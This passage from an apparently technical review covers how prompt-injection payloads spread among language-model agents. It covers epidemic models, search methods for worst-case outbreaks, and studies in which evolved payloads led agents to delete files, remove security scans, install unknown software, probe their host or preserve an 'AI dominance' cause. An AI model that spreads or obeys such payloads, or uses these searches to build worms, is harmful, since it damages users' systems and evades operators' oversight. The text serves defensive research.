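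Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, fitted both standard models to the spread of alarm, which is an emotional state rather than a compromise. In 20 simulated evacuations, 24 agents with different personalities moved through a building, saw and heard those nearby, and updated their emotions with a Gemini model. The average share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds. It then fell as the agents reached a safe area, and settled at 22%.

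The typical error was 7.6 percentage points for the SIS model and 12.8 for the SIR model. Neither could reproduce both phases with a single pair of infection and recovery rates, because the SIS curve can't overshoot its plateau and the SIR curve has no plateau. The agents' surroundings changed during the outbreak, so a recovery rate that increased in the safe area might fit better.

The estimated R0 also depended heavily on the model. Durupinar's SIS fits to individual runs gave a median R0 of 1.4, while the SIR fit to the average curve gave 5.0. The SIR model could match the lasting alarm only with a recovery rate near zero, which inflated R0.

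Durupinar also let transmission increase more than proportionally with the share of alarmed agents, as it would with reinforcement, but this did not improve the fit. The average curve, however, combines runs that ended with anywhere from 0 to 76% of agents alarmed, which could hide a tipping point. Some alarm may also have come directly from the evacuation. In a shorter version of the experiment, the apparent effect of alarmed neighbours disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between runs and for the passage of time.

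### Can simple models still rank conditions?

A simple model could predict the wrong outbreak sizes and still be useful if it ranks the conditions correctly. Suppose it predicts outbreaks of 10%, 25%, 40% and 60% under four conditions, and the actual sizes are 35%, 55%, 80% and 95%. The predictions are too low by about 33 percentage points on average, but an operator who used them to decide which condition to fix first would still choose correctly.

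Classical models suggest that in networks with a few highly connected agents, those agents are the most effective place to attack. Passaro and colleagues' experiments give some support for this. Overturning a convention never took more committed agents at the best-connected positions than at random ones, or more at random positions than at the least-connected ones. In the most unequal network, the median share needed was 3% at the best-connected positions, 16% at random ones and 35% at the least-connected. The expected ranking of whole networks was less reliable, appearing in only five of eight combinations of model and convention.

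The defence tests in *From Spark to Fire* support the same conclusion. In LangGraph, checking messages before delivery reduced the fitted $q$ from 0.42 to 0.07 and final infection from 80% to 18%. A stricter version reduced them to 0.04 and 4%. However, Xie and colleagues estimated $q$ from these same outbreaks, so its agreement with final infection doesn't show that a simple model could have predicted beforehand which outbreaks would be larger.

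A model fails to rank posts by spread when it overestimates some and underestimates others. On Baumann and Starnini's sparsest network, the averaged response made three posts spread too easily but missed the sudden large cascade of the gun-rights post. If it had exaggerated the spread of every post, it would have preserved their order much better.

A proper test would start with one-to-one measurements of $q$, along with separate measurements of contacts and recovery. Researchers would publish a predicted ranking for new combinations of payload, model, network and defence, and only then run the full agent populations. They could score the ranking with Kendall's tau:

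$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{total number of pairs}}.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average. All six pairs of the four conditions above are in the right order, so the ranking scores 1 despite the large errors. The simple model should also beat an even simpler baseline, such as ranking conditions by first-hop success alone. The test should include payloads that need reinforcement and payloads that change as they spread, since a model that ignores both effects could score well on a test without them.

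Each condition also needs enough runs. If outbreak sizes under the same condition have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the difference between two averages of 20 runs each has a standard error of about 8 points, so differences of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance.

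## Turning the metrics into objectives for automated search

An automated search uses the results so far to decide which conditions to simulate next, whereas researchers testing a predicted ranking choose the conditions beforehand. The search therefore needs a failure objective whose value differs even between conditions that are almost equally dangerous. The epidemic metrics are natural candidates, but each of them fails to reflect such small differences under some conditions.

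Most of the search methods come from testing aircraft and self-driving cars. No published study appears to apply adaptive stress testing or importance splitting, both described below, to compromise spreading between language-model agents, so the agent examples in this section are invented.

### What the search can vary and what counts as failure

A configuration specifies everything the search may change: which agents start compromised, who contacts whom, when each agent acts, how much it remembers and which model it runs. There are 161,700 ways to choose which three of 100 agents start compromised. With five networks, four memory settings, three schedules and three mixes of models, that makes about 29 million configurations. If 100 agents each act once in each of 50 rounds, a single run takes 5,000 model calls, and trying every configuration once would take about 146 billion.

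*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of this kind as a random map from parameters to the states of all the agents over time. A second function reduces those states to a few summary numbers. For a population of AI agents, the states are the logs described earlier, and the summary could be the number of infected agents in each round.

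The search also needs a definition of failure, such as "more than half of the agents infected at least once within 50 rounds". In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use "falsification" to mean the search for any run that violates such a limit. They measure how close a run came to failure by its robustness, which is positive if the system stayed within the limit and negative if it didn't. Here, robustness is 0.5 minus the fraction of agents infected at least once by round 50. A run that reaches 30% has a robustness of 0.2, and one that reaches 70% has −0.2.

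Xie and colleagues use a stricter definition for false claims, which requires the average adoption probability to stay above a threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds. This excludes outbreaks that agents or operators quickly reverse. The exclusion makes sense for a false consensus but less so for a payload that steals data, since a brief infection may be enough.

If failure is defined carelessly, the search can find trivial failures. For example, if it may choose the number of seeds, it can "infect" more than half of the agents by seeding more than half of them. Driving tests have a similar problem, because a simulated car can always cause a crash by driving recklessly. One solution, described by Corso and colleagues, is to penalise simulated drivers that break traffic laws. For agents, the simplest solution is to fix the number of seeds or count only the agents infected after the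 start.

### Where each metric gives no direction

Suppose a population has 1,000 agents with random contacts and one seed, and recovery makes agents immune. The number of infections each agent causes follows a Poisson distribution. The metrics then change with R0 as follows:

| $R_0$ | Mean size over all runs | Chance that over half become infected | Generations until half are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
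| 0.2 | 0.1% | almost 0 | never |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | almost 0 | never |
| 2 | 64% | 80% | 10 |
| 3 | 88% | 94% | 6 |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 4 |

(The last column comes from the average equations and applies to outbreaks that take off.)

Far below the threshold, the mean outbreak size changes little with R0. Raising R0 from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples transmission but adds fewer than four infected agents out of 1,000. A search usually changes one setting slightly at a time, so it may have to detect a difference of a small fraction of one agent. With 20 runs at an R0 of 0.2, the standard error of the mean is 0.14 agents.

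The chance that an outbreak exceeds a given size is even less useful there. If one run in 1,000 becomes a large outbreak, a set of 20 runs will include no large outbreaks 98% of the time. The estimate is then zero, the same as for a configuration in which the payload can't spread at all.

Mean outbreak size again separates configurations poorly when R0 is high. It rises by only about ten percentage points between an R0 of 3 and 5, and roughly half of that rise comes from fewer outbreaks dying out early. The time to reach half of the agents still falls from six generations to four, so it can separate configurations with almost the same mean size.

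The time to reach a given level of compromise is undefined when an outbreak dies out first. Assigning every such run a time of 50 rounds gives all the harmless configurations the same score. Averaging only the runs that reach the level is worse. Suppose one configuration reaches it once in 20 runs, in round 8, and another reaches it in all 20 runs, in round 12 on average. A search that minimises this average would choose the first configuration, even though it rarely reaches the level.

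The reproduction number changes over the whole range, which makes it the best guide when outbreaks are still small. However, maximising it can lead a search to favour a smaller outbreak. In the earlier star network with lasting immunity, a compromised coordinator infects about 20 of its 100 workers and the outbreak ends. A search that maximised the seed's direct infections would rank this network above one in which each agent infects two others and 80% of the population ends up infected.

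Calculating R0 from a fitted model has a different weakness. Xie and colleagues divide by the recovery rate, so the ratio becomes unstable when recovery is close to zero and has no finite value for their star network. In these cases, they only check whether the network is above the threshold. This yes-or-no result can't guide a search because it doesn't measure whether one candidate is closer to the threshold than another.

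### A staged objective

Since the metrics are informative in different places, a search can switch between them, and there are precedents for this. Corso and colleagues give an objective that measures how close a run came to failure if it didn't fail, and how probable the run was if it did. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes an optional term that distinguishes between runs that don't end in failure.

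For outbreaks, let $\hat R$ be the reproduction number estimated from agents infected early, $F$ the share of runs that failed, and $T$ the median round in which the infected fraction passed one half. One possible score is

$$
J = \begin{cases}
\hat R/(1+\hat R) & \text{if no run failed,}\\
1 + F & \text{if some runs failed, but fewer than 95\%,}\\
3 - T/50 & \text{if at least 95\% of runs failed.}
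\end{cases}
$$

The score is below 1 in the top case, between 1 and 2 in the middle case and at least 2 in the last, so a configuration that fails more often can't score lower than one that merely has a higher $\hat R$. The 95% and the order of the stages are choices. Someone who cares more about speed than certainty could use time in an earlier stage.

Here are five configurations, each with 100 agents, one seed and 20 runs:

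| Configuration | $\hat R$ | Mean size | Runs that failed | Median time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate teams, memory cleared often | 0.2 | 1% | 0 of 20 | – | 0.17 |
| B: separate teams, memory kept | 0.6 | 2% | 0 of 20 | – | 0.38 |
| C: shared channel, memory cleared often | 1.5 | 33% | 8 of 20 | not reached | 1.40 |
| D: shared channel, memory kept | 3.0 | 94% | 20 of 20 | round 18 | 2.64 |
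| E: as D, but agents read messages sooner | 3.0 | 94% | 20 of 20 | round 9 | 2.82 |

The share of failed runs can't separate A from B, and mean size separates them by only one agent. Neither metric separates D from E. A search using the staged score would detect from A and B that keeping memory makes the outcome worse, long before any run failed. It would also keep improving after D, when every run already counts as a failure.

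The score still has a flat region at the bottom. If $R_0$ is 0.02, two out of three evaluations with 20 runs will contain no infections, so their $\hat R$ is zero. An earlier stage could use events that precede infection, such as the share of readers that stored the payload without passing it on.

The staged score has a more serious weakness when agents need several infected senders to become infected. In the earlier example of reinforcement, a single seed gives an R0 of 0.4, but an outbreak that starts with 20 infected agents spreads widely. This population's staged score would be 0.29, so the search would move on to other configurations. One remedy is to evaluate each configuration with one seed and again with a larger group, and keep the higher score. This takes twice as much computation.

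### Lucky runs and mistaken judges

A search that tries many configurations will find some that look dangerous by luck. Suppose it tries 1,000 configurations with 20 runs each, and every one of them has a true failure rate of 5%. There is a 92% chance that at least one will fail in five or more of its runs. The researchers would then report a failure rate of 25% or more for a configuration no worse than the other 999.

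Rerunning the best configurations with new random draws and reporting only the new results avoids this. In this example, 200 new runs would produce about ten failures and bring the estimate back to around 5%. Because a full set of 20 runs takes 100,000 model calls, it also makes sense to start with perhaps five runs for every configuration and add more only for those that look promising.

Bayesian optimisation uses this kind of budget more carefully. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts the scores of untried configurations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the configuration that seems most worth trying and updates the surrogate with the result. According to Corso and colleagues, the method suits simulations that are random or need a lot of computation. Its usual surrogate, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many variables and many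 data points. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a surrogate to look for failures and to estimate the probability of failure.

Memory length and contact rate suit a surrogate because nearby values usually give similar results. A surrogate is a poor fit for choosing which three agents to seed, because agents with adjacent numbers, such as 17 and 18, may have nothing in common. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines parts of high-scoring configurations and changes a few details at random, may work better for such choices. Corso and colleagues note that these algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best answer but can handle very large search spaces, and that researchers have used them successfully to test collision avoidance between several aircraft.

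Rerunning does not correct for a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, with its 1% chance of a false alarm per round, has a 3% chance when agents discuss security incidents, because their ordinary messages resemble the payload. After 50 rounds without any payload in circulation, it will have flagged 78% of the agents in a security team at least once, compared with about 40% in other teams. A search for runs with more than half of the agents infected would select security teams, and new runs would reproduce the false result.

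Researchers can detect this by repeating the best configurations with a harmless text in place of the payload. If the outbreak still appears, it is a false positive from the judge. They can also keep back a second test for infection, such as a protected record of actions, and apply it only after the search has finished, so that the search cannot exploit that test's errors.

Defining failure by current infections would also help, because independent false alarms wouldn't build up from round to round. It wouldn't help with agents that the judge flags in every round because their job is to write about attacks.

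### The worst failure and the most likely one

Suppose a search finds two ways to infect more than half of 100 agents. One needs five independent events with a probability of 0.1 each and infects 98 agents. The other needs three independent events with a probability of 0.2 each and infects 55. The smaller outbreak is 800 times as likely, with a probability of 0.8% compared with 0.001% for the larger one. A search for the worst failure would return the larger outbreak, while a search for the most likely failure would return the smaller one. Operators would probably want to fix the smaller one first, since its size multiplied by its probability is about 450 times greater.

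Corso and colleagues treat these as different tasks and add a third, estimating the probability that any failure occurs. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers these sampling methods together with formal methods, which are meant to identify every state a system can reach.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to nearly collide when equipped with prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. They argue that likelihood matters because almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough, as when another car swerves into your lane at the last moment.

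The method works step by step. A learning program chooses a disturbance $x_t$, meaning anything in the surroundings that chance would otherwise decide. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance in its current state $s_t$, whether a failure has occurred and, if not, how far away it is. The program then receives

$$
\text{reward} = \begin{cases}
\log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at each step before the end,}\\
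B & \text{if the run ends in failure,}\\
-d & \text{if it ends without one,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $B$ is a bonus and $d$ is the miss distance. Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so among the runs that fail, the most probable one has the highest reward.

With agents, the disturbances could be who meets whom, which query triggers retrieval and whether an agent adopts the payload. The miss distance could be the number of further infections needed to reach 51, but the penalty per missing agent must be large enough. With a bonus of zero and a penalty of one point per missing agent, the 0.8% outbreak scores $\ln 0.008 = -4.8$. A fairly ordinary run that stops at 49 infected agents might score −3, with −1 for its probability and −2 for missing by two agents. The search would then favor the run without an outbreak. Subtracting 100 points per missing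 agent solves this. Lee and colleagues likewise require a large enough gap between the bonus and the penalty.

This reward gives every failed run the same bonus, whether the outbreak infected 51 agents or 98. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changed the reward to account for both severity and likelihood. Researchers could do the same for outbreaks by making $B$ grow with the number of infected agents.

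If all of the roughly $3 \times 10^{78}$ ways to divide 100 agents into pairs are equally likely, every run gets the same log-probability for its pairings. Only the adoption decisions and other events with unequally likely outcomes then affect which failure counts as most likely. An attacker's choice of seeds has no natural probability, so it is better to let the search pick the most dangerous seeds and treat only the rest as chance.

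Many simulators don't reveal their internal state, so Lee and colleagues have the program choose a seed for the random-number generator at each step instead of choosing the disturbance directly. The program builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. At each step it either opens a new branch or follows an existing one, favoring branches that have led to high rewards and adding a bonus for those it has seldom visited. After opening a new branch, it chooses the remaining seeds at random and uses the result to update its estimates for every branch along the path. Running the simulator again with the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly.

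That last property may not hold for language-model agents, because a hosted model can give different answers to identical input. Researchers could store every reply and reuse it when the program returns to the same branch. Each new branch would still need fresh model calls for every agent in every remaining round, so tree search over full agent simulations would be expensive.

Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version that runs two simulators in parallel and looks for the most likely failure that occurs in one but not the other. A company about to change its agents' model or memory settings could use it to find outbreaks that could happen only after the change.

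*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) points out that falsification methods tend to converge on one kind of failure. The results can then seem more complete than they are. If a search keeps returning outbreaks that start at the coordinator, operators who protect the coordinator still know little about outbreaks through shared files. Keeping the best result for each type of network or route of spread, instead of only the best overall, would reduce this problem.

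### Estimating the chance of a rare outbreak

If a configuration never fails in 299 ordinary runs, researchers can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, because a rate that high would produce no failures in 299 runs less than 5% of the time. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, but it would require about 18,400 runs for the same claim, so the simpler calculation is better when no run has failed. Neither method applies to runs chosen by a search, because they aren't a random sample of normal runs.

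Much rarer outbreaks need a method other than plain sampling, which estimates a probability $p$ from $n$ runs with a relative error of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. If $p$ is one in 10,000, reducing the relative error to 10% takes about a million runs, of which only about 100 produce an outbreak.

Importance splitting breaks the rare event into steps that are less rare. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces the idea to the 1950s. For an outbreak, the number of agents infected so far gives natural levels:

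| Agents infected so far | Chance of getting there from the previous level | Chance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |

Researchers start 3,600 runs, of which about 360 reach four infected agents. They save the complete state of each of those runs at that moment and stop the others when they die out. They then start 3,600 new runs from saved states chosen at random, about 360 of which reach ten infected agents, and so on. Multiplying the four observed fractions gives the estimate. With $n$ runs per level its relative error is about

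$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.9}{0.1\,n}} = \sqrt{\frac{36}{n}},$$

which is 10% when $n$ is 3,600. That makes 14,400 partial runs in total, about a seventieth of what plain sampling needs.

This idealised figure assumes that researchers know in advance which levels have a probability of 0.1, that the estimates at the four levels are independent, and that every saved state at a level has the same chance of reaching the next. The last assumption is doubtful for agents. Ten infected agents in one closed team are much less dangerous than ten that include the coordinator, and if all ten have already recovered, the outbreak is over. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) explains that the levels often come from an "importance function", which need not be a simple count. The function could, for instance, count the susceptible agents that infected agents are about to contact.

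The saving in model calls may also be smaller than the saving in runs, because most plain runs die out after a few rounds and use few calls, while runs that start from 24 infected agents tend to last longer.

Clémençon, Cousien and colleagues (2013), in *On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis*, tried splitting on epidemic models of human disease, with much more modest results. In one model with discrete generations, plain sampling gave an estimate of about 1.4% for the chance of at least 90 infections. Versions of splitting that kept half of the runs at each step gave about 0.1%, too low by more than a factor of ten, while versions that kept 95% agreed with plain sampling. But in the simple continuous-time models, the versions that agreed best kept only 1%, so one cannot safely copy the setting from one model to another.

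The clearest case for splitting came from a model of HIV in Cuba. In a million plain runs, the estimated chance of an epidemic of at least 8,800 cases was 1.7 in 10,000. When Clémençon and colleagues divided these runs into batches of 1,000, 84% of the batches contained no such epidemic. Splitting with 1,000 runs at a time gave an average estimate of 1.5 in 10,000, with a standard error of 3.0 in 10,000, compared with 4.0 in 10,000 for a plain batch. Plain simulation could match that precision with fewer than twice as many runs, and a single splitting estimate would still be very uncertain.

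They also tested importance sampling, which speeds up infection and slows recovery so that large outbreaks become common, then weights each run to correct for the change. The correction caused numerical problems in a population of only 120. Language-model agents would add another difficulty, because researchers would have to know how much a change to the model altered the probability of each reply.

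Splitting leaves the agents unchanged, but the simulator must copy everything that could affect the future, including contexts, memories, files and unread messages. The copies also have to develop differently. If the schedule is fixed and the models always give the same reply to the same input, every copy of a saved state will repeat the same run, and 3,600 runs will provide no more information than the saved states did.

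### Choosing the seeds

Seed placement accounts for most of the 29 million configurations in the earlier example, but a well-known method greatly reduces the number of placements to evaluate. In 2003 David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos studied influence maximisation, the problem of choosing a fixed number of people in a network so that something spreads from them as far as possible. Their method picks the seed with the largest expected outbreak, then repeatedly adds whichever seed increases it most. For three seeds among 100 agents, it evaluates $100 + 99 + 98 = 297$ sets of seeds instead of 161,700.

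Suppose an outbreak from agent A reaches 40 agents on average, one from B reaches 38 and one from C reaches 20. A and B work in the same team, and 35 of the agents they reach are the same, while C reaches none of the agents that A or B reaches. Starting from A and B, the two best individual seeds, infects 43 agents. The step-by-step method picks A and then C, which infects 60.

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos proved that this method achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible expected outbreak size in the independent cascade model, where each infected agent gets one independent chance to infect each neighbour. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a seed never adds more to a group of seeds than it would to part of that group.

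Agents that need several senders to become infected can break this condition. If every agent needs three infected neighbours, the first two seeds infect no other agents, wherever they are placed. The step-by-step method then has no basis for choosing those two seeds and may miss a group of three that would infect everyone. In such populations, a search would have to try groups of neighbouring agents together.

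### Screening with a cheap model

Researchers can estimate the expected outbreak sizes in that calculation without full agent simulations. They can measure adoption and recovery in small experiments, put the values into an epidemic model that runs in a fraction of a second, and use the results to choose which configurations to simulate in full.

The model fitted by Xie and colleagues is a candidate for the low-compute screening stage because it can take any network as input and needs only two parameters. They also tried a version that adds up the influence of all the senders and converts the total into a probability. It fitted the fully connected group almost as well as the version described earlier, in which each sender gets a separate chance, but its typical error for the one-way chain was 13 percentage points instead of 3. The fitted adoption probability differed so much between networks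 that researchers should measure it again for each type of network they screen.

A model that takes little compute also allows a faster kind of search. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues adapt simulations so that one run estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the outcome, whereas an ordinary search has to rerun the simulation for every parameter it changes. Random, all-or-nothing events such as infections make this difficult, and the researchers warn that the estimates can fail when a simulation differs too much from the equations for its average behavior. The method can adjust an infection rate, but it can't directly choose which of two agents should be the seed.

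Suppose researchers screen 10,000 configurations with a low-compute model and fully simulate the 100 that score highest. At 100,000 model calls each, the simulations take 10 million calls instead of a billion. But the screening model may have rejected some of the worst configurations, particularly those where agents reinforce each other or change the payload. So the researchers should also simulate a random sample of the rejected ones. If they simulate 50 and find none dangerous, the dangerous share could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is more than 500 of the 9,900 rejected configurations.

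## What automated searches have found

At least two studies have searched automatically for payloads that spread between language-model agents, scoring each candidate by its spread. OpenAI has also found self-copying injections while training models to attack its own agents. All three efforts varied the payload but mostly kept the network, memory settings and schedule fixed, so they cover only one part of the search described in the previous section.

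### Evolved payloads in coding teams

Papadopoulos and colleagues used an evolutionary search to write the system prompt of the first infected agent. In each generation, a language model wrote new versions of the candidate prompts, and each version was scored by how well its cause spread to the other agents in a simulation. The simulation used the coding team described earlier, with six agents that each had 30 turns. Two of the causes were mostly benign (the welfare of whales and of AI systems) and two were harmful (one country's dominance and AI's dominance over humans).

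The benign causes spread with every model tested, except among the DeepSeek V3.2 agents that never wrote to memory. AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The most harmful behaviour was rare even where AI dominance spread. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash probed the cloud machine that hosted them in only one of 20 trials, though they more often wrote scripts to preserve or spread the cause.

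The researchers tried one network in which the seed could message all five other agents, and another in which it could message only one agent, which could reach the rest. Payloads that evolved in the first network did poorly in the second, mostly because they failed at the second hop. The search objective probably explains much of this, because a seed that can message everyone gets a perfect score by persuading all five agents itself, even if none of them passes the cause on. The previous section described the same weakness in a search that maximises the seed's direct infections.

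### Chains of brief meetings

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied spread over many hops by having agents meet in pairs. After each meeting, the software erased both agents' contexts, so a payload could survive only in their files. One of each agent's files held its identity and goals. The agent could edit this file, and the software inserted it into the system prompt at the start of every session.

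Following every infected agent would soon have required too many simulations, so the researchers fixed the number of meetings per hop and divided them evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of meetings that produced an infection estimates $p$, the adoption probability at that hop. They conclude that a payload will tend to spread exponentially if infected agents meet more than $1/p$ others. This is the usual epidemic threshold restated, because an agent that meets more than $1/p$ susceptible agents infects more than one of them on average.

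The paper illustrates the method with an example diagram that has six meetings per hop and one new infection at the third hop, a rate of about 16%. At that rate, an infected agent would have to meet more than six others for the infection to keep spreading. Even if these were real data, one infection in six meetings would be very weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval is 0.4% to 64%, so the required number of meetings could be from two to more than 200.

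In the experiments with payloads that told agents to carry out a specific action, the infection rates were much higher. They also depended on where the infected agent had stored the payload:

| Where the sender keeps the payload | Share of infected agents | Other agent infected | Sender failed to pass it on | Other agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (identity file) | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
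| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Averaging over the two kinds of later agent gives a $p$ of about 0.50, so the threshold is two meetings. If every infected agent used another file and the rate stayed at 17%, the threshold would be six meetings. Most of the difference comes from senders that ignored or overlooked the payload when it wasn't in their system prompt. Stopping agents from editing that prompt could therefore slow the spread considerably, even if they were just as easy to persuade.

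Outbreaks above this threshold can still die out by chance. The rule also assumes that the meetings are with susceptible agents and that $p$ stays the same from hop to hop.

For the action payloads, $p$ did stay roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. Four of these payloads spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The four actions were leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly marking a programmer's files, deleting a user's files, and installing software from an unknown source. Some agents adopted and passed on the software installation payload but inspected the software before running it, so fewer agents carried out the action than spread the payload. A fifth payload, designed to steal secrets, never spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 despite several attempts, but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

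The causes from the coding teams spread less reliably in the chains, so the researchers ran a new search. It scored each payload over two hops on how well it spread and how well it kept its original cause. They then tested the resulting payloads over as many as ten hops. Some high-scoring payloads were among those described earlier that kept spreading while the original idea faded. Testing on longer chains was essential because a two-hop score can't detect a change that appears only at the fifth or sixth hop.

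### Susceptible models and a short warning

No model was equally resistant in every setting. GPT-5.4 agents rejected AI dominance in the coding team, but in the chains they were about as susceptible to the action payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune in the chains. Even the seed agent refused to spread the payload, removed it from its own file and warned the other agent. A search for benign actions that would spread between Sonnet agents also found none. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its identity file was empty.

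Agents without a defined identity were easier to infect. Coding tasks reduced infection, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and did not pass the payload on. Telling agents that they were communicating over a social network also reduced infection, because they trusted the messages less.

The strongest protection was a paragraph in the identity file that warned about self-spreading patterns of thought. It stopped the spread almost completely, and when the researchers repeated the search against warned agents, they found no payload that overcame it. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the payload. Recovery therefore depends on contact with resistant agents, whereas the standard SIS and SIR models assume a fixed recovery probability. A population with enough warned agents could clear an infection faster than its recovery rate without them would suggest.

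Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a payload had to spread through public posts. The same search methods produced no successful payload, partly because unrelated posts diluted the payload's influence. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding conventional malware that overwrote the agent's identity file. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at this kind of spread but no evidence that any was very successful.

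The researchers give several reasons for judging the risk real but currently limited. Finding a payload for a particular goal is relatively expensive and may fail, developers' defences against jailbreaks also work against harmful payloads, and a simple warning helps. Attackers also often have easier options. In a coding team, one compromised agent already gives access to the shared machine, and on an open social network an attacker can flood the site with posts. Spread between agents becomes more useful when the target is an agent deep inside a company, which outsiders can't contact directly. The researchers expect such arrangements to become more common.

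### Second-hop survival as a stopping rule

The search's cost may be a smaller obstacle than that verdict suggests. For one model in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search's calls to the target model cost $1.71.

In that study, an AI agent proposed payloads, ran them in simulated workplaces and social groups, and used the logs to see where the spread had failed. The researchers monitored the search and redirected it when it stalled. They scored candidates by second-hop survival, the share of runs in which the payload infected an assistant through a file that another infected assistant had written. This avoids the problem in the coding teams, because infections directly from the original file don't count toward the score, however many there are.

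The researchers divided 12 simulations into six for searching and six for validation. The search agent could run and inspect candidates only on the first six. The search stopped when a payload exceeded 50% second-hop survival on both sets. If several payloads qualified, the researchers chose the one that spread best and most consistently. They then kept its instructions for spreading fixed and tested them in 36 new simulations with new files, users, tasks and attacker goals.

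| Model | Runs used in the search | Cost of calls to the model | Second-hop survival in the test | The same with security-critical goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 | $1.71 | 92% | 78% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 372 | $33.18 | 67% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 932 | $89.44 | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | $198.58 | 57% | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 571 | $58.97 | not tested | not tested |

The costs exclude the researchers' time and the search agent itself, which may have cost much more. The search on Grok 4.6 ended early because of cost, when second-hop survival had reached about 20%.

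The validation set guards against payloads that work only because of a quirk in the six search simulations, such as one document that everyone happens to read. But a search that tries many candidates will find some that pass by luck. With one run in each of six validation simulations, a payload with a true second-hop survival of 40% would have a measured survival above 50% about 18% of the time. The 36 test simulations avoid this problem because they were not used to choose the payload.

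Testing the same spreading instructions with unseen goals shows whether they work more generally. A payload tuned to make assistants recommend a particular soft drink might spread only because the request is harmless and easy to fit into any document. The instructions also worked with other goals for all four models, although second-hop survival was lower for every model when all the goals were security-critical. In that case, Luna and Kimi-K2.6 fell below the 50% threshold for ending the search.

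The held-out test was fairly close to the development conditions. The same agent software ran in both, and the users and their tasks were synthetic. The researchers also tuned a separate payload for each model, so the table doesn't show how well a payload for one model would spread on another.

A second-hop survival above 50% doesn't imply a reproduction number above 1 either. Suppose the original file infects an average of three assistants and each of these infects an average of 0.8 others, with both counts following Poisson distributions. The payload reaches a second hop in 81% of runs, but the outbreak shrinks on average with each generation. The longer chains and the large simulations described earlier are better evidence of sustained spread.

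For the version of the attack without the attacker's server, every revision the search produced did worse than the starting text, so the researchers tested that text unchanged. This untuned payload infected 21% of assistants in the experiment, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That result may not indicate what a longer search would find.

### GPT-Red's self-copying injections

OpenAI describes GPT-Red as a model that attacks other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. The company uses it to train its production models to resist attacks. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed in the post "Self-replicating prompt injections exist" that this kind of training had produced injections that agents copied into their own output.

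CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, quotes the post's description of the objective, which was for the injection to achieve the usual aim of an attack and also make the target model repeat the injection on a public output channel. The targets worked in training environments, with an emphasis on tasks that used email, calendars and similar services.

OpenAI discovered self-replicating prompt injections in June 2026, during adversarial training of GPT-5.6. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes examples in which agents copied an injection into an email reply, a file and Slack messages. In one example the agent also deleted a folder of reports, and in another it removed a security scan from a build script. The tool calls were all simulated, and OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulation.

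A GPT-Red-style model based on GPT-5.4-mini produced the email and file attacks, which worked on a target based on the same model. Cross also credits GPT-Red with the Slack attack, but CBINEWS reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, found it and that the target was also GPT-5.5.

Neither account reports a reproduction number, an outbreak size or a time to saturation. Cross points out that the published examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents. The several steps in the Slack example are messages that a single agent reads in turn. Of the five events described earlier, the objective covers action and passing on but doesn't require further infection. An agent that copies an injection into every email it sends has an R0 of zero if none of the recipients' agents obeys it.

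The disclosure shows that a search can find self-copying injections when copying is part of its objective. It does not report an adoption rate for a second agent, which would be the next thing to measure. OpenAI now includes self-replication attacks in its training and expects future models to resist them better.

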